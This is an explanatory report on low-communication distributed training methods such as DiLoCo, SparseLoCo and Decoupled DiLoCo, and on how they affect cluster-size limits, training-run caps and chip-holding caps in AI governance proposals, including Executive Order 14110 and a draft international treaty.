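# Low-communication distributed training and limits on AI cluster size

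## What do limits on clusters, runs and chip holdings each restrict?

Low-communication distributed training is a family of methods for training a single AI model at several sites that exchange little data. Developers of the largest models used to put all the chips for a training run in one place, because the chips had to exchange very large amounts of data every few seconds. Several proposals for government oversight of AI development relied on this practice, and would limit large groups of connected chips or require owners to register them. If a developer can spread the same work over many smaller groups, such rules may cover less than their drafters intended. Other rules apply to the amount of computation used to train one model or the number of chips one owner holds, and the new methods affect those rules differently.

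### How developers train a model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that training sets. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how far its predictions miss the real text, and compute a gradient, which lists how fast the error would change with each parameter. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large run takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps.

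The first stage of training, pre-training, teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, and has traditionally taken most of the computation. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. It often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user, and does not change its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many developers now use extra computation at inference to get better answers. A rule that counts only training does not cover this computation.

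Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a run's size is its total number of FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on one trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

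FLOP measure the amount of computation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. The conversion depends on the number format. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres uses the 8-bit speed. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no faster 8-bit mode therefore counts as one H100-equivalent under the proposed agreement and as half of one in Epoch AI's database.

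### Why training favoured one cluster

A single chip would need centuries for a large run, so developers divide the work. In data-parallel training, several replicas (full copies of the model, each usually occupying a number of chips) process different text at the same time. At the end of every step they average their gradients, so that all the copies make the same change and stay identical. No replica can start the next step until it receives the average. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains that developers traditionally relied on specialised high-bandwidth networks for this exchange, inside a single cluster, a group of chips joined by links fast enough to work on one task in sync.

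The time it takes to send a gradient depends heavily on the speed of the link. The gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model has one entry per parameter. At two bytes each, the entries come to 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. A link of 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), an ordinary speed for one connection inside an AI cluster, carries that in 2.8 seconds. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second takes 11,200 seconds, or a little over three hours.

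Whether a delay is tolerable depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. Suppose that 1,024 H100s run at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, and that each step covers four million tokens. By the rule of thumb, a step takes 6 × 70 billion × 4 million, or 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP, which the chips finish in about four seconds. Engineers can mostly hide a three-second exchange, because a cluster has many such links working in parallel and can send the gradient for some layers of the model while still computing the rest. If each exchange takes three hours, as it does over the home connection, training on one trillion tokens requires 250,000 steps, with 12 days of computing and almost 89 years of waiting. The actual wait would be even longer, because the usual averaging procedure moves roughly twice the size of the gradient per replica.

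The obstacle to training across sites was the bandwidth needed at each step, more than the distance itself. A company could remove it by paying for very fast fibre between sites or by exchanging less data. DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication method, reduces the exchange by letting each site train alone for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

### Three quantities to limit

A cluster-size limit forbids clusters above a set computing capacity or requires owners to register them. It restricts how many operations per second one connected group of chips can perform. A run cap limits the total FLOP used to train one model, wherever the chips are. The European Union and California use such thresholds to attach duties to a model without forbidding it. A chip-stock cap limits the total computing capacity that a state or company may hold, whether or not the chips are connected.

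Consider a company that owns 60,000 H100s, with 20,000 at each of three distant sites, and trains one model on all of them for 100 days. At 40 percent of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, the run uses about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster-size limit of 25,000 H100-equivalents would allow this, so long as the law treats the sites as separate clusters. A run cap of 10^26 FLOP would forbid the run. A cap of 50,000 on chip holdings would forbid the company from owning this many chips, even if it used them only to serve customers.

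To check compliance with a cluster-size limit, an inspector must find out how many chips of each type are at a site and which links connect them. The inspector needs to know where the site is, but can then establish most of this by visiting, without examining the software, because chips and cables are physical objects.

Enforcing a run cap requires far more information. An inspector can calculate how many operations a machine performed from its chip count, chip speed, running time and the share of capacity in use, but the cap applies to the operations used to train a model. The inspector must therefore find out which operations went into which model. This includes checking whether the chips were training or serving users, whether jobs at two sites updated the same weights, and whether this month's job resumed from a copy saved last month. The evidence is in training code, logs, saved copies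 of the model, and measurements of power and network traffic. Some of it is easy to falsify, and much of it is commercially secret.

To enforce a cap on chip holdings, an inspector needs an inventory of chips made, sold, resold and destroyed, but doesn't need to know what the chips compute. The original case for governing AI through hardware is strongest here, because computing power in this sense is a physical good that can be "identified, counted, and tracked" (*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) and its supply chain has several bottlenecks. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make those processors. They add that China has an emerging supply chain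 of its own. An inventory also has a different kind of gap, because it shows who owns a chip, and a developer can rent chips instead of owning them.

### Why large clusters looked easy to find

The largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, which Kryś and colleagues equate with the electricity supply of about 80,000 households. A site that large needs a grid connection, construction permits and a lot of cooling, all of which leave traces.

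Outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing capacity, as the research group Epoch AI does using mostly public sources. Its analysts search satellite images for cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and infer the power of the computers inside. From the power and the likely type of chip, they calculate H100-equivalents. Air-quality permits for the diesel generators provide a cross-check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry uses these methods and company disclosures to estimate one operating site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. SemiAnalysis sells a model that also uses satellite images, according to the Federation of American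 Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

However, Epoch AI warns that this method misses many sites below 100 megawatts. It estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside. Intelligence services can do better than a research group with commercial images. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents easily and sites of 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and think sites below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

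Power consumption explains most of those differences. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.2 kilowatts with its share of the server and network, based on a ratio that Epoch AI takes from a newer Nvidia system. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 120 megawatts, 1,000 need 1.2 megawatts, and 16 need about as much as three home chargers for electric cars.

Satellite images show how much computing capacity a site has, but a cluster-size limit restricts how much of it is networked together, and the network links run underground or inside the buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they have a common owner or operator and stand near each other, as a rule of thumb within 10 kilometres, but the buildings "may or may not be networked together".

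### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required reports on both clusters and training runs but prohibited neither. Companies developing potential "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks, had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and their safety tests. The interim threshold for reporting on a model was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

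To count as such a cluster, machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter"; to be connected, directly or through other machines, by data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s; and to have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A cluster exactly at this threshold, running at 40 percent of its maximum, would reach the other threshold, 10^26 operations, in 29 days.

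The order named no number format, so it is less clear how many chips the threshold represented. Ten to the twentieth operations per second is about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and 50,500 at 8 bits. It is 25,000 at the 8-bit speed Nvidia advertises "with sparsity", a mode that skips multiplications by zero and doubles the nominal figure. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal specified speed without sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it did not specify whether to measure at 8 or 16 bits.

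The bureau's draft also raised the link speed in the definition from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which narrowed it because machines joined at 200 Gbit/s would no longer count. But the draft dropped the words about a single data centre, so two buildings with a fast enough connection could now form one cluster. It still referred to "data center networking", and whether that covers a cable between cities is open to argument. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

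Another part of the order linked the two measures more closely. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the department set its own conditions, this provision covered a model only if it both took more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster that met the definition. It would not have covered a foreign customer who used several smaller clusters for one run, however many operations the run took. The drafters evidently assumed that a run of that size needed one big cluster, which was reasonable in 2023.

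President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, four months after the bureau published its draft, as the White House confirmed to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

### The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues go much further, with a complete draft treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty. They concede that the political will for it does not exist.

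The treaty's core is a cap on training runs, with several thresholds. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For post-training, the ban would begin at 10^23 FLOP, and the draft treats all further training of models that predate the treaty as post-training. The post-training threshold is lower because between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of these models, so nobody could recall them, but a treaty could still forbid large modifications. For permitted runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty's technical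 body could grant exceptions, for example for self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the ceiling, and the largest runs of 2025 used a hundred times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year on the estimate they use. The treaty would also restrict research on AI methods for the same reason.

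A cluster-size limit supports the cap. Every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the coalition by its government and monitored by inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of these clusters listing the location, type, number and interconnections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. The limit of 16 is based on the run thresholds. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone with an undeclared set could therefore train a small model unnoticed but would need a long time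 to train a forbidden one, unless they had several sets and could combine them.

The drafters recognized that proviso, and their definition of a cluster differs from the American ones in kind as well as in size. Chips count together if they meet any of three conditions: they are in the same place, their servers are connected by links totaling more than 25 Gbit/s, or they are "networked to perform workloads together". A separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is meant to hinder illicit distributed training.

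| | Executive Order 14110 | 2024 proposed rule | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity that triggers the rule | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or more than 1,280 GB of memory |
| The same in H100s | 25,000 to 101,000, depending on the count | 50,500 to 101,000 | 16 |
| Connection between chips | Over 100 Gbit/s and in one data centre | Over 300 Gbit/s | One place, or over 25 Gbit/s, or joint work over any network |
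| Time to send a 140 GB gradient at the stated speed | 11 seconds | 4 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Duty | Report | Report each quarter | Keep in a declared, monitored facility |

The clause on joint work closes a legal gap that both American texts left open, because small groups of chips working together in different cities would count as one cluster even over a home internet connection. Inspectors could no longer rely on counting chips and measuring cables alone. They would also have to discover that two ordinary-looking rooms are working on the same model, so enforcing the cluster-size limit would require the same kind of evidence as enforcing a run cap.

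The treaty has no cap on chip holdings in the strict sense, since a country or company could hold any number of chips as long as they were in declared facilities. Parties would track every AI chip from fabrication to installation, announce transfers 14 days ahead and stop production at any plant that the coalition cannot monitor. To keep a country from stockpiling hardware and then leaving the treaty, the coalition's Executive Council may also limit how many chips the world makes in a year, which would restrict the growth of the total stock.

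Inspectors would verify how the chips in those facilities are used. The draft mentions resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-running declared work to check the declared result. Where inspectors could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The coalition could also slow the links between chips to help inspectors tell permitted inference from forbidden training. This depends on separate servers being able to answer users with little traffic between them, whereas conventional data-parallel training has to exchange the 140-gigabyte gradient and would spend nearly all its time waiting on slow links.

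## How can distant sites train one model with little communication?

Data-parallel training stalls on slow links because the replicas exchange a full gradient at every step. They can reduce the traffic by communicating less often or sending smaller messages, and the main methods for training across sites now do both.

### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Communicating less often during training is an old idea. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure), several workers train separate copies of the model and average their weights only occasionally. Researchers had tried such schemes under various names, notably in federated learning, where phones train a shared model without uploading their owners' data. But they could not determine from theory how rarely the workers could average their weights without losing the benefit of working in parallel.

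Workers can communicate less by training separate copies of a model and averaging them only occasionally, but the copies may drift so far apart that their average is no better than any one of them. For a simple class of problems, Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that the mean squared distance between the copies and their average is at most 4η²G²H², where η is the step size, G is a bound on the size of the gradients and H is the number of steps between averages. The step size usually shrinks during training, so the drift shrinks too. For these problems, if H grows no faster than the square root of the total number of steps, K workers make progress about K times as fast as one worker, as they would if they averaged at every step. A run with four times as many steps can therefore use intervals twice as long.

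The proof covers only strongly convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A language model's error, as a function of its weights, has a far more complicated shape, so the case for using the method on language models rests on experiments.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) made the idea work for language models of up to 400 million parameters in *DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication". They replaced plain SGD with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which scales each weight's steps using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. They also replaced plain averaging with a second optimiser that treats the sites' combined progress as a gradient. In their main experiment, eight replicas exchanged updates every 500 steps and ended with slightly better predictions than data-parallel training with the same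 amount of computation.

### One round of DiLoCo

Let θ stand for the shared weights and M for the number of replicas. Each round has six steps:

1. **Copy.** Every site starts from the same weights, so θᵢ = θ for each site i.
2. **Train alone.** Each site takes H steps with AdamW on its own share of the data and sends nothing to the others. These are the inner steps.
3. **Compute the pseudo-gradient.** Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
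4. **Average.** The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and take the mean: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. **Take an outer step.** The software first updates a running total of past changes, called the momentum: m ← βm + Δ. It then changes the shared weights: θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm). This rule is Nesterov momentum. Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate α to 0.7 and β to 0.9.
6. **Broadcast.** Every site receives the new θ and the next round begins.

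With α = 1 and β = 0, the outer step reduces to plain averaging of the weights. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly. The sites don't need a central server, because each can receive the average and perform step 5 itself. The sites don't share AdamW's running averages.

Suppose a model has a single weight of 1.00 and two sites each train a copy for 500 steps. Site A's copy falls to 0.80 and site B's to 0.90, so the pseudo-gradients are 0.20 and 0.10, and their mean is 0.15. The momentum, initially zero, becomes 0.15. The outer step subtracts 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15), or about 0.20, and both sites restart from 0.80. Plain averaging would have given 0.85, so DiLoCo moves the weight further in the direction both sites moved it.

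In the second round, site A lowers the weight by 0.06 and site B raises it by 0.02. The mean pseudo-gradient is only 0.02, but the momentum is now 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.155. The outer step subtracts 0.7 × (0.02 + 0.9 × 0.155), or about 0.11, and the weight becomes 0.69. Most of this change comes from the first round's momentum. Over many rounds, changes the sites agree on build up, while those they disagree on largely cancel. Each site has sent two numbers in 1,000 steps, whereas it would have sent 1,000 with data-parallel training.

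The outer optimiser adds settings that a developer has to choose, and choosing them by trial and error on a large model could take a lot of compute. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that the best outer learning rate depends on the number of replicas and on H, but hardly at all on the size of the model. A developer can therefore find the best rate using small models.

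For the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, a site that takes 250,000 steps with H = 500 makes 500 exchanges. Over a home connection of 100 Mbit/s, the waiting time falls from almost 89 years to 65 days, which is still far more than the 12 days of computing. At 1 Gbit/s, the wait is six and a half days.

### How fast the links must be

Charles and colleagues simulated how fast the link between sites has to be for several large models. They measured compute utilisation, the share of time that chips spend computing instead of waiting for an exchange. The table gives the required speeds in Gbit/s for a 405-billion-parameter model with the architecture of Meta's Llama 3, at 26 seconds of computing per step.

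| Compute utilisation | Data-parallel | DiLoCo, H = 10 | DiLoCo, H = 50 | DiLoCo, H = 100 | DiLoCo, H = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 126.5 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 222.3 | 72.0 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 268.3 | 126.5 | 28.1 | 16.0 | 6.2 |
| 95% | 323.8 | 184.2 | 59.6 | 33.9 | 13.3 |
| 99% | 323.8 | 268.3 | 184.2 | 126.5 | 59.6 |

At 50 percent utilisation, data-parallel training needs 126.5 Gbit/s, while DiLoCo with H = 100 needs 2.0 Gbit/s. A rough calculation for DiLoCo gives a similar result. At two bytes per parameter, the pseudo-gradient is 6,480 gigabits, which takes 54 minutes to send at 2.0 Gbit/s, and 100 steps of 26 seconds take 43 minutes. The chips therefore compute for a little under half the time.

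But few developers would let expensive chips stand idle half the time, and DiLoCo's advantage shrinks at higher utilisation. With H = 100, it reduces the required connection speed 63-fold at 50 percent utilisation but only 2.6-fold at 99 percent. DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of H, but the sites still send the whole model in each exchange and stop training until it finishes. To reach 99 percent utilisation, they must complete each exchange within about 26 seconds after 43 minutes of computing.

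The bandwidth needed also depends on the type of model. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion parameters to synchronise but needs relatively little computing per step, so the sites have less time between exchanges for each gigabyte they must send. In the simulation, it needs 4.3 Gbit/s at 50 percent utilisation with H = 100, twice as much as the 405-billion-parameter model.

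These numbers come from a simulator that models the links between data centres and ignores the networks inside them. They measure how long the chips wait, not whether a 405-billion-parameter model would learn as well with DiLoCo. The largest model that Charles and colleagues trained had 10 billion parameters.

### Sending the model in fragments

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, addressed the bursts with three changes.

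First, the sites divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronise them in turn. With H = 100 and two fragments, they exchange one half of the model at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other half at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still goes 100 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic is the same, but each burst is half as large. In the experiments, each fragment had three layers, so a 24-layer model had eight fragments and its peak traffic fell eightfold.

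Second, the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives, a step or more later, each site applies the outer step to it and mixes the result with its own current version, which has changed in the meantime. An even mix worked well. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, delays of up to ten steps raised the error by less than 0.2 percent. A signal takes a fraction of a second to travel between continents, which is short compared with a training step of several seconds.

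Third, the sites send each number in the pseudo-gradient as four bits instead of 16 or 32. One bit gives the sign and three give the exponent, so each number becomes plus or minus a power of two. The receiving site adds the numbers at 32-bit precision, which keeps rounding errors from accumulating in the sum.

In the streaming paper's simulation, training a model with 100 billion parameters at 99 percent utilisation and H = 100 requires 471.5 Gbit/s with data-parallel training and 184.2 with plain DiLoCo. Using fragments reduces the DiLoCo figure to 19.3, adding training during the exchange reduces it to 5.2, and adding four-bit numbers reduces it to 1.4. The three changes help most at high utilisation, where plain DiLoCo does worst.

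Larger models can need less bandwidth under this scheme. In simulation, reaching 99 percent utilisation requires 3.0 Gbit/s for a model with one billion parameters and 1.4 Gbit/s for one with 100 billion. The larger model has more data to send, but each step takes much longer, which leaves more time to send it.

In an actual training run of a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens, the traffic between sites fell from 441 terabytes to 1.1 terabytes. Synchronizing less often reduced it by a factor of 100, and sending shorter numbers reduced it by another factor of four. Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to advance in step, so one slow site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this restriction.

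### Sending only the largest changes

A site can shrink its messages further with top-k sparsification, which leaves out most of the pseudo-gradient. The site sends only the k largest values in each block of weights, and the rest are treated as zero. In their streaming experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that this made the model clearly worse, while using fewer bits per number did no harm.

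Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, traced the problem to the outer momentum. They suspect that the momentum keeps pushing the few weights whose changes went through, until those weights dominate later updates. Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the shared momentum. Instead, each site keeps a record of everything it has not yet sent and adds it to the next message, a technique called error feedback. If eᵢ is the record at site i, a round of SparseLoCo replaces steps 3 to 5 of DiLoCo with the following:

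- The site adds its new pseudo-gradient to the slightly reduced record: eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ, with β = 0.95.
- It selects the k largest values in each block and rounds them to a few bits. The result, sᵢ, is the message.
- It subtracts what it has sent from the record: eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ.
- All sites average the messages and subtract the average, times the outer learning rate, from the shared weights.

Suppose a model has four weights and each site may send one value per round. A site's first pseudo-gradient is (0.20, 0.05, −0.02, 0.04). It sends the 0.20 and keeps a record of the rest, (0, 0.05, −0.02, 0.04). In the next round its pseudo-gradient is (0.06, 0.04, −0.01, 0.01), and adding 95 percent of the record gives about (0.06, 0.09, −0.03, 0.05). The site now sends the second value, although the first weight changed more in this round, because small changes that persist add up in the record until they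 are large enough to send.

Sarfi and colleagues argue that the record also replaces the missing momentum, since both accumulate past changes. In their tests on models with 512 million parameters, removing the outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.76 to 2.87. When each site instead kept its own momentum and repeatedly deleted the largest entries from it, as error feedback does, the loss stayed at 2.76. This is good evidence for their explanation, at least in small models.

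Up to 20 participants at a time used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 values and sends 64 from each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block. Two bits allow four levels, and 12 bits can identify any position because 2¹² is 4,096. A block therefore takes 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values as 32-bit numbers would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as much.

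The compression ratio is high partly because the baseline is 32-bit numbers. It falls to 73 against the 16-bit numbers that many developers use for gradients, and to 18 against the four-bit numbers of Streaming DiLoCo. Positions take up 768 of the 896 bits. In theory, about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues kept the simple 12-bit code because a more compact one slowed the software down.

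The ratio also applies more to uploads than to downloads. When sites average complete pseudo-gradients, they can add them together as they pass them along, so the traffic per site hardly depends on the number of sites. SparseLoCo's messages contain different positions from each site, and in the Covenant-72B run every participant downloaded every other participant's message. At the settings above, one message is about 2 gigabytes, and with 20 participants each downloads 19 messages, or 37 gigabytes. Ordinary averaging with 16-bit numbers would take about 270 gigabytes in each direction, so SparseLoCo reduces uploads by a factor of nearly 140 but downloads by a factor of only seven.

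Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange followed 20 minutes of computing and took 70 seconds on average, with speeds of at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. These figures don't fit the size of the messages, because downloading 37 gigabytes at 500 Mbit/s would take ten minutes. They would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second. The links would then be eight times as fast, at about 4 Gbit/s for downloads, which is still ordinary for a data centre.

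A developer can't simply multiply the savings from exchanging updates less often and sending fewer values each time, because with more steps between exchanges, more of the weights change in ways that matter and the sites have to send more of them. In tests by Sarfi and colleagues on a model with 512 million parameters and eight replicas, sending 3 percent of the values worked best with 15 steps between exchanges (H = 15), while sending 25 percent worked best with 100.

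The Covenant-72B run synchronized every 30 training steps (H = 30). If two sites trained the 70-billion-parameter model with that interval and the same compression, each message would take about two and a half minutes over the 100 Mbit/s home connection. The messages would add a total of 15 days of waiting to 12 days of computing. Training would be slow but feasible if each site had the computing hardware for a full replica.

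### Splitting one replica across sites

DiLoCo, Streaming DiLoCo and SparseLoCo all assume that each site can hold a full replica of the model. The weights and AdamW's two running averages come to three numbers per parameter, or 12 bytes at the usual 32-bit precision. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes 840 gigabytes, which requires eleven H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A 405-billion-parameter model requires 61, before counting the memory for intermediate results.

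Several small sites can hold one replica between them by splitting the model into groups of layers, a technique called pipeline parallelism. The first site runs the text through its layers and passes the resulting numbers, called activations, to the second site, and so on to the last. Gradients then travel back along the same route. The sites split each batch into many small pieces and work on different pieces at the same time, so that one site doesn't sit idle while another computes.

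This traffic is much harder to reduce, because the activations and gradients have to cross every boundary at every step, whatever the value of H. Covenant-72B represents each token with 8,192 numbers between layers, and each participant processed about 393,000 tokens per step. If two sites had shared a replica, each would have sent the other 6.4 gigabytes every 40 seconds at 16 bits per number, which requires a continuous 1.3 Gbit/s in each direction. A participant with a full replica uploads only 2 gigabytes every 20 minutes.

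Larger models make the problem somewhat easier. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the activations per token but roughly quadruples the computation, so the sites have more time to send each activation. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) credits this observation, the square-cube law, to SWARM, an earlier system that combined pipeline and data parallelism for training over slow networks.

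Compressing activations is risky because an error at one boundary passes through all the later layers and grows. *Subspace Networks* (2025), by the company Pluralis Research, avoids this by changing the model. The designers choose a small set of k directions in advance and constrain certain weight matrices so that each layer can add to the activations only along those directions. Each layer then passes on the token's original representation plus a combination of the k directions. The receiving site can look up the original representation, so the sender transmits only k numbers per token instead of thousands, and the receiver reconstructs the activations exactly.

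Pluralis reports up to 100 times less traffic and no loss in training quality, and says it has trained models with billions of parameters over 80 Mbit/s links. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on detecting faulty or malicious participants in this kind of training, describes the same technique as workable across four regions at 60 Mbit/s.

In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined the technique with SparseLoCo and found that compressing the activations raised the loss. In their design, a well-equipped data centre can hold one replica while a group of small sites shares another. With 512 million parameters and four sites per replica, eightfold compression raised the loss from 2.73 to 2.84, and 96-fold compression raised it to 2.96. The loss was slightly lower when half of the replicas used no compression. Obeidi and colleagues explain that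 the constraint biases each replica's updates, and that this bias builds up over the many steps between exchanges. Pluralis had tested the technique with exchanges at every step, so the bias had no time to build up.

Splitting replicas over slow links is possible but less mature than DiLoCo. Obeidi and colleagues simulated a 70-billion-parameter model split into four parts, with eightfold compression, and found that links between 100 Mbit/s and 1 Gbit/s would keep the chips busy more than 97 percent of the time. They did not train any model larger than one billion parameters.

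### Chips, memory and power

All these methods reduce communication between sites. Inside a site, the chips that hold a replica still need a fast network, unless the developer also splits the replica. Douillard and colleagues point out in the original DiLoCo paper that, with M sites, each needs only about 1/M of the chips, but the total number does not fall. Every training step takes as many operations as before, and they concede that DiLoCo uses computation and data less efficiently than a single cluster that takes more, smaller steps.

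DiLoCo uses two-thirds more memory because it stores five numbers per parameter instead of the usual three. The extra two are a copy of the last shared weights and the outer momentum. For a 100-billion-parameter model, this raises memory use from 1,200 to 2,000 gigabytes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its memory threshold at 1,280 gigabytes, so the extra memory would make the total exceed the threshold if it all had to be on the AI chips.

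The sites need the additional numbers only during an exchange and can keep them in the servers' ordinary memory the rest of the time. Streaming DiLoCo needs them for only one fragment at a time, so the extra load on the chips' own memory is about 2 percent for a model of that size. The Covenant-72B software similarly swapped the error-feedback record and AdamW's running averages in and out so that the chips never held both in full.

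The methods also don't save electricity, since a chip draws about the same power however far away the other replicas are. At 1.2 kilowatts per H100, the company with 60,000 chips at three sites needs 72 megawatts in total, the same as at a single site, but each site needs only 24 megawatts.

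## What changes when the sites no longer wait for one another?

DiLoCo lets sites train alone for hundreds of steps, but at the end of each round they all have to wait for the slowest. The outer step uses the average of all the pseudo-gradients, so it can't start until the last one arrives. Suppose eight sites exchange updates every 100 steps, and seven take five seconds per step while the eighth takes six. The seven finish in 500 seconds and wait 100 seconds for the eighth, so they are idle for a sixth of every round. If one site breaks down, the rest stop until engineers repair it or restart the run without it. Streaming DiLoCo has the same weakness.

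Large runs break down often because they use so many chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 1,000 chips has a failure about every nine hours, and a run on 150,000 chips has one about every three and a half minutes.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

In April 2026 Google published a version of DiLoCo in which no replica waits for any other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes independent replicas that train continuously, each on its own share of the data, and a central synchroniser that holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. The synchroniser does so little arithmetic that it runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

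In Google's experiments, the software divides the model into 24 fragments of roughly equal size and synchronises one fragment per training step, so H = 24. Each exchange has five parts:

1. **Report.** After every step, each replica sends the synchroniser a count of the steps it has taken and the tokens it has processed since it last received the fragment.
2. **Quorum.** The synchroniser waits until at least K replicas have reported. In most of the experiments K was 1.
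3. **Grace window.** If there is time to spare, the synchroniser waits a little longer so that more replicas can take part.
4. **Merge.** It collects the fragment from the replicas that have reported, combines their changes in a weighted average and takes the outer step.
5. **Return.** It sends the new fragment to all replicas. Each one overwrites its own version and carries on training.

The grace window does not slow training, because the replicas keep computing during the exchange, which may take up to two training steps. The spare time is therefore two steps minus the time taken to reach the quorum and to merge and send the fragment. If a step takes five seconds, the quorum is reached after two seconds and the transfer takes four, the synchroniser has four seconds to spare and can use most of them to wait for late replicas.

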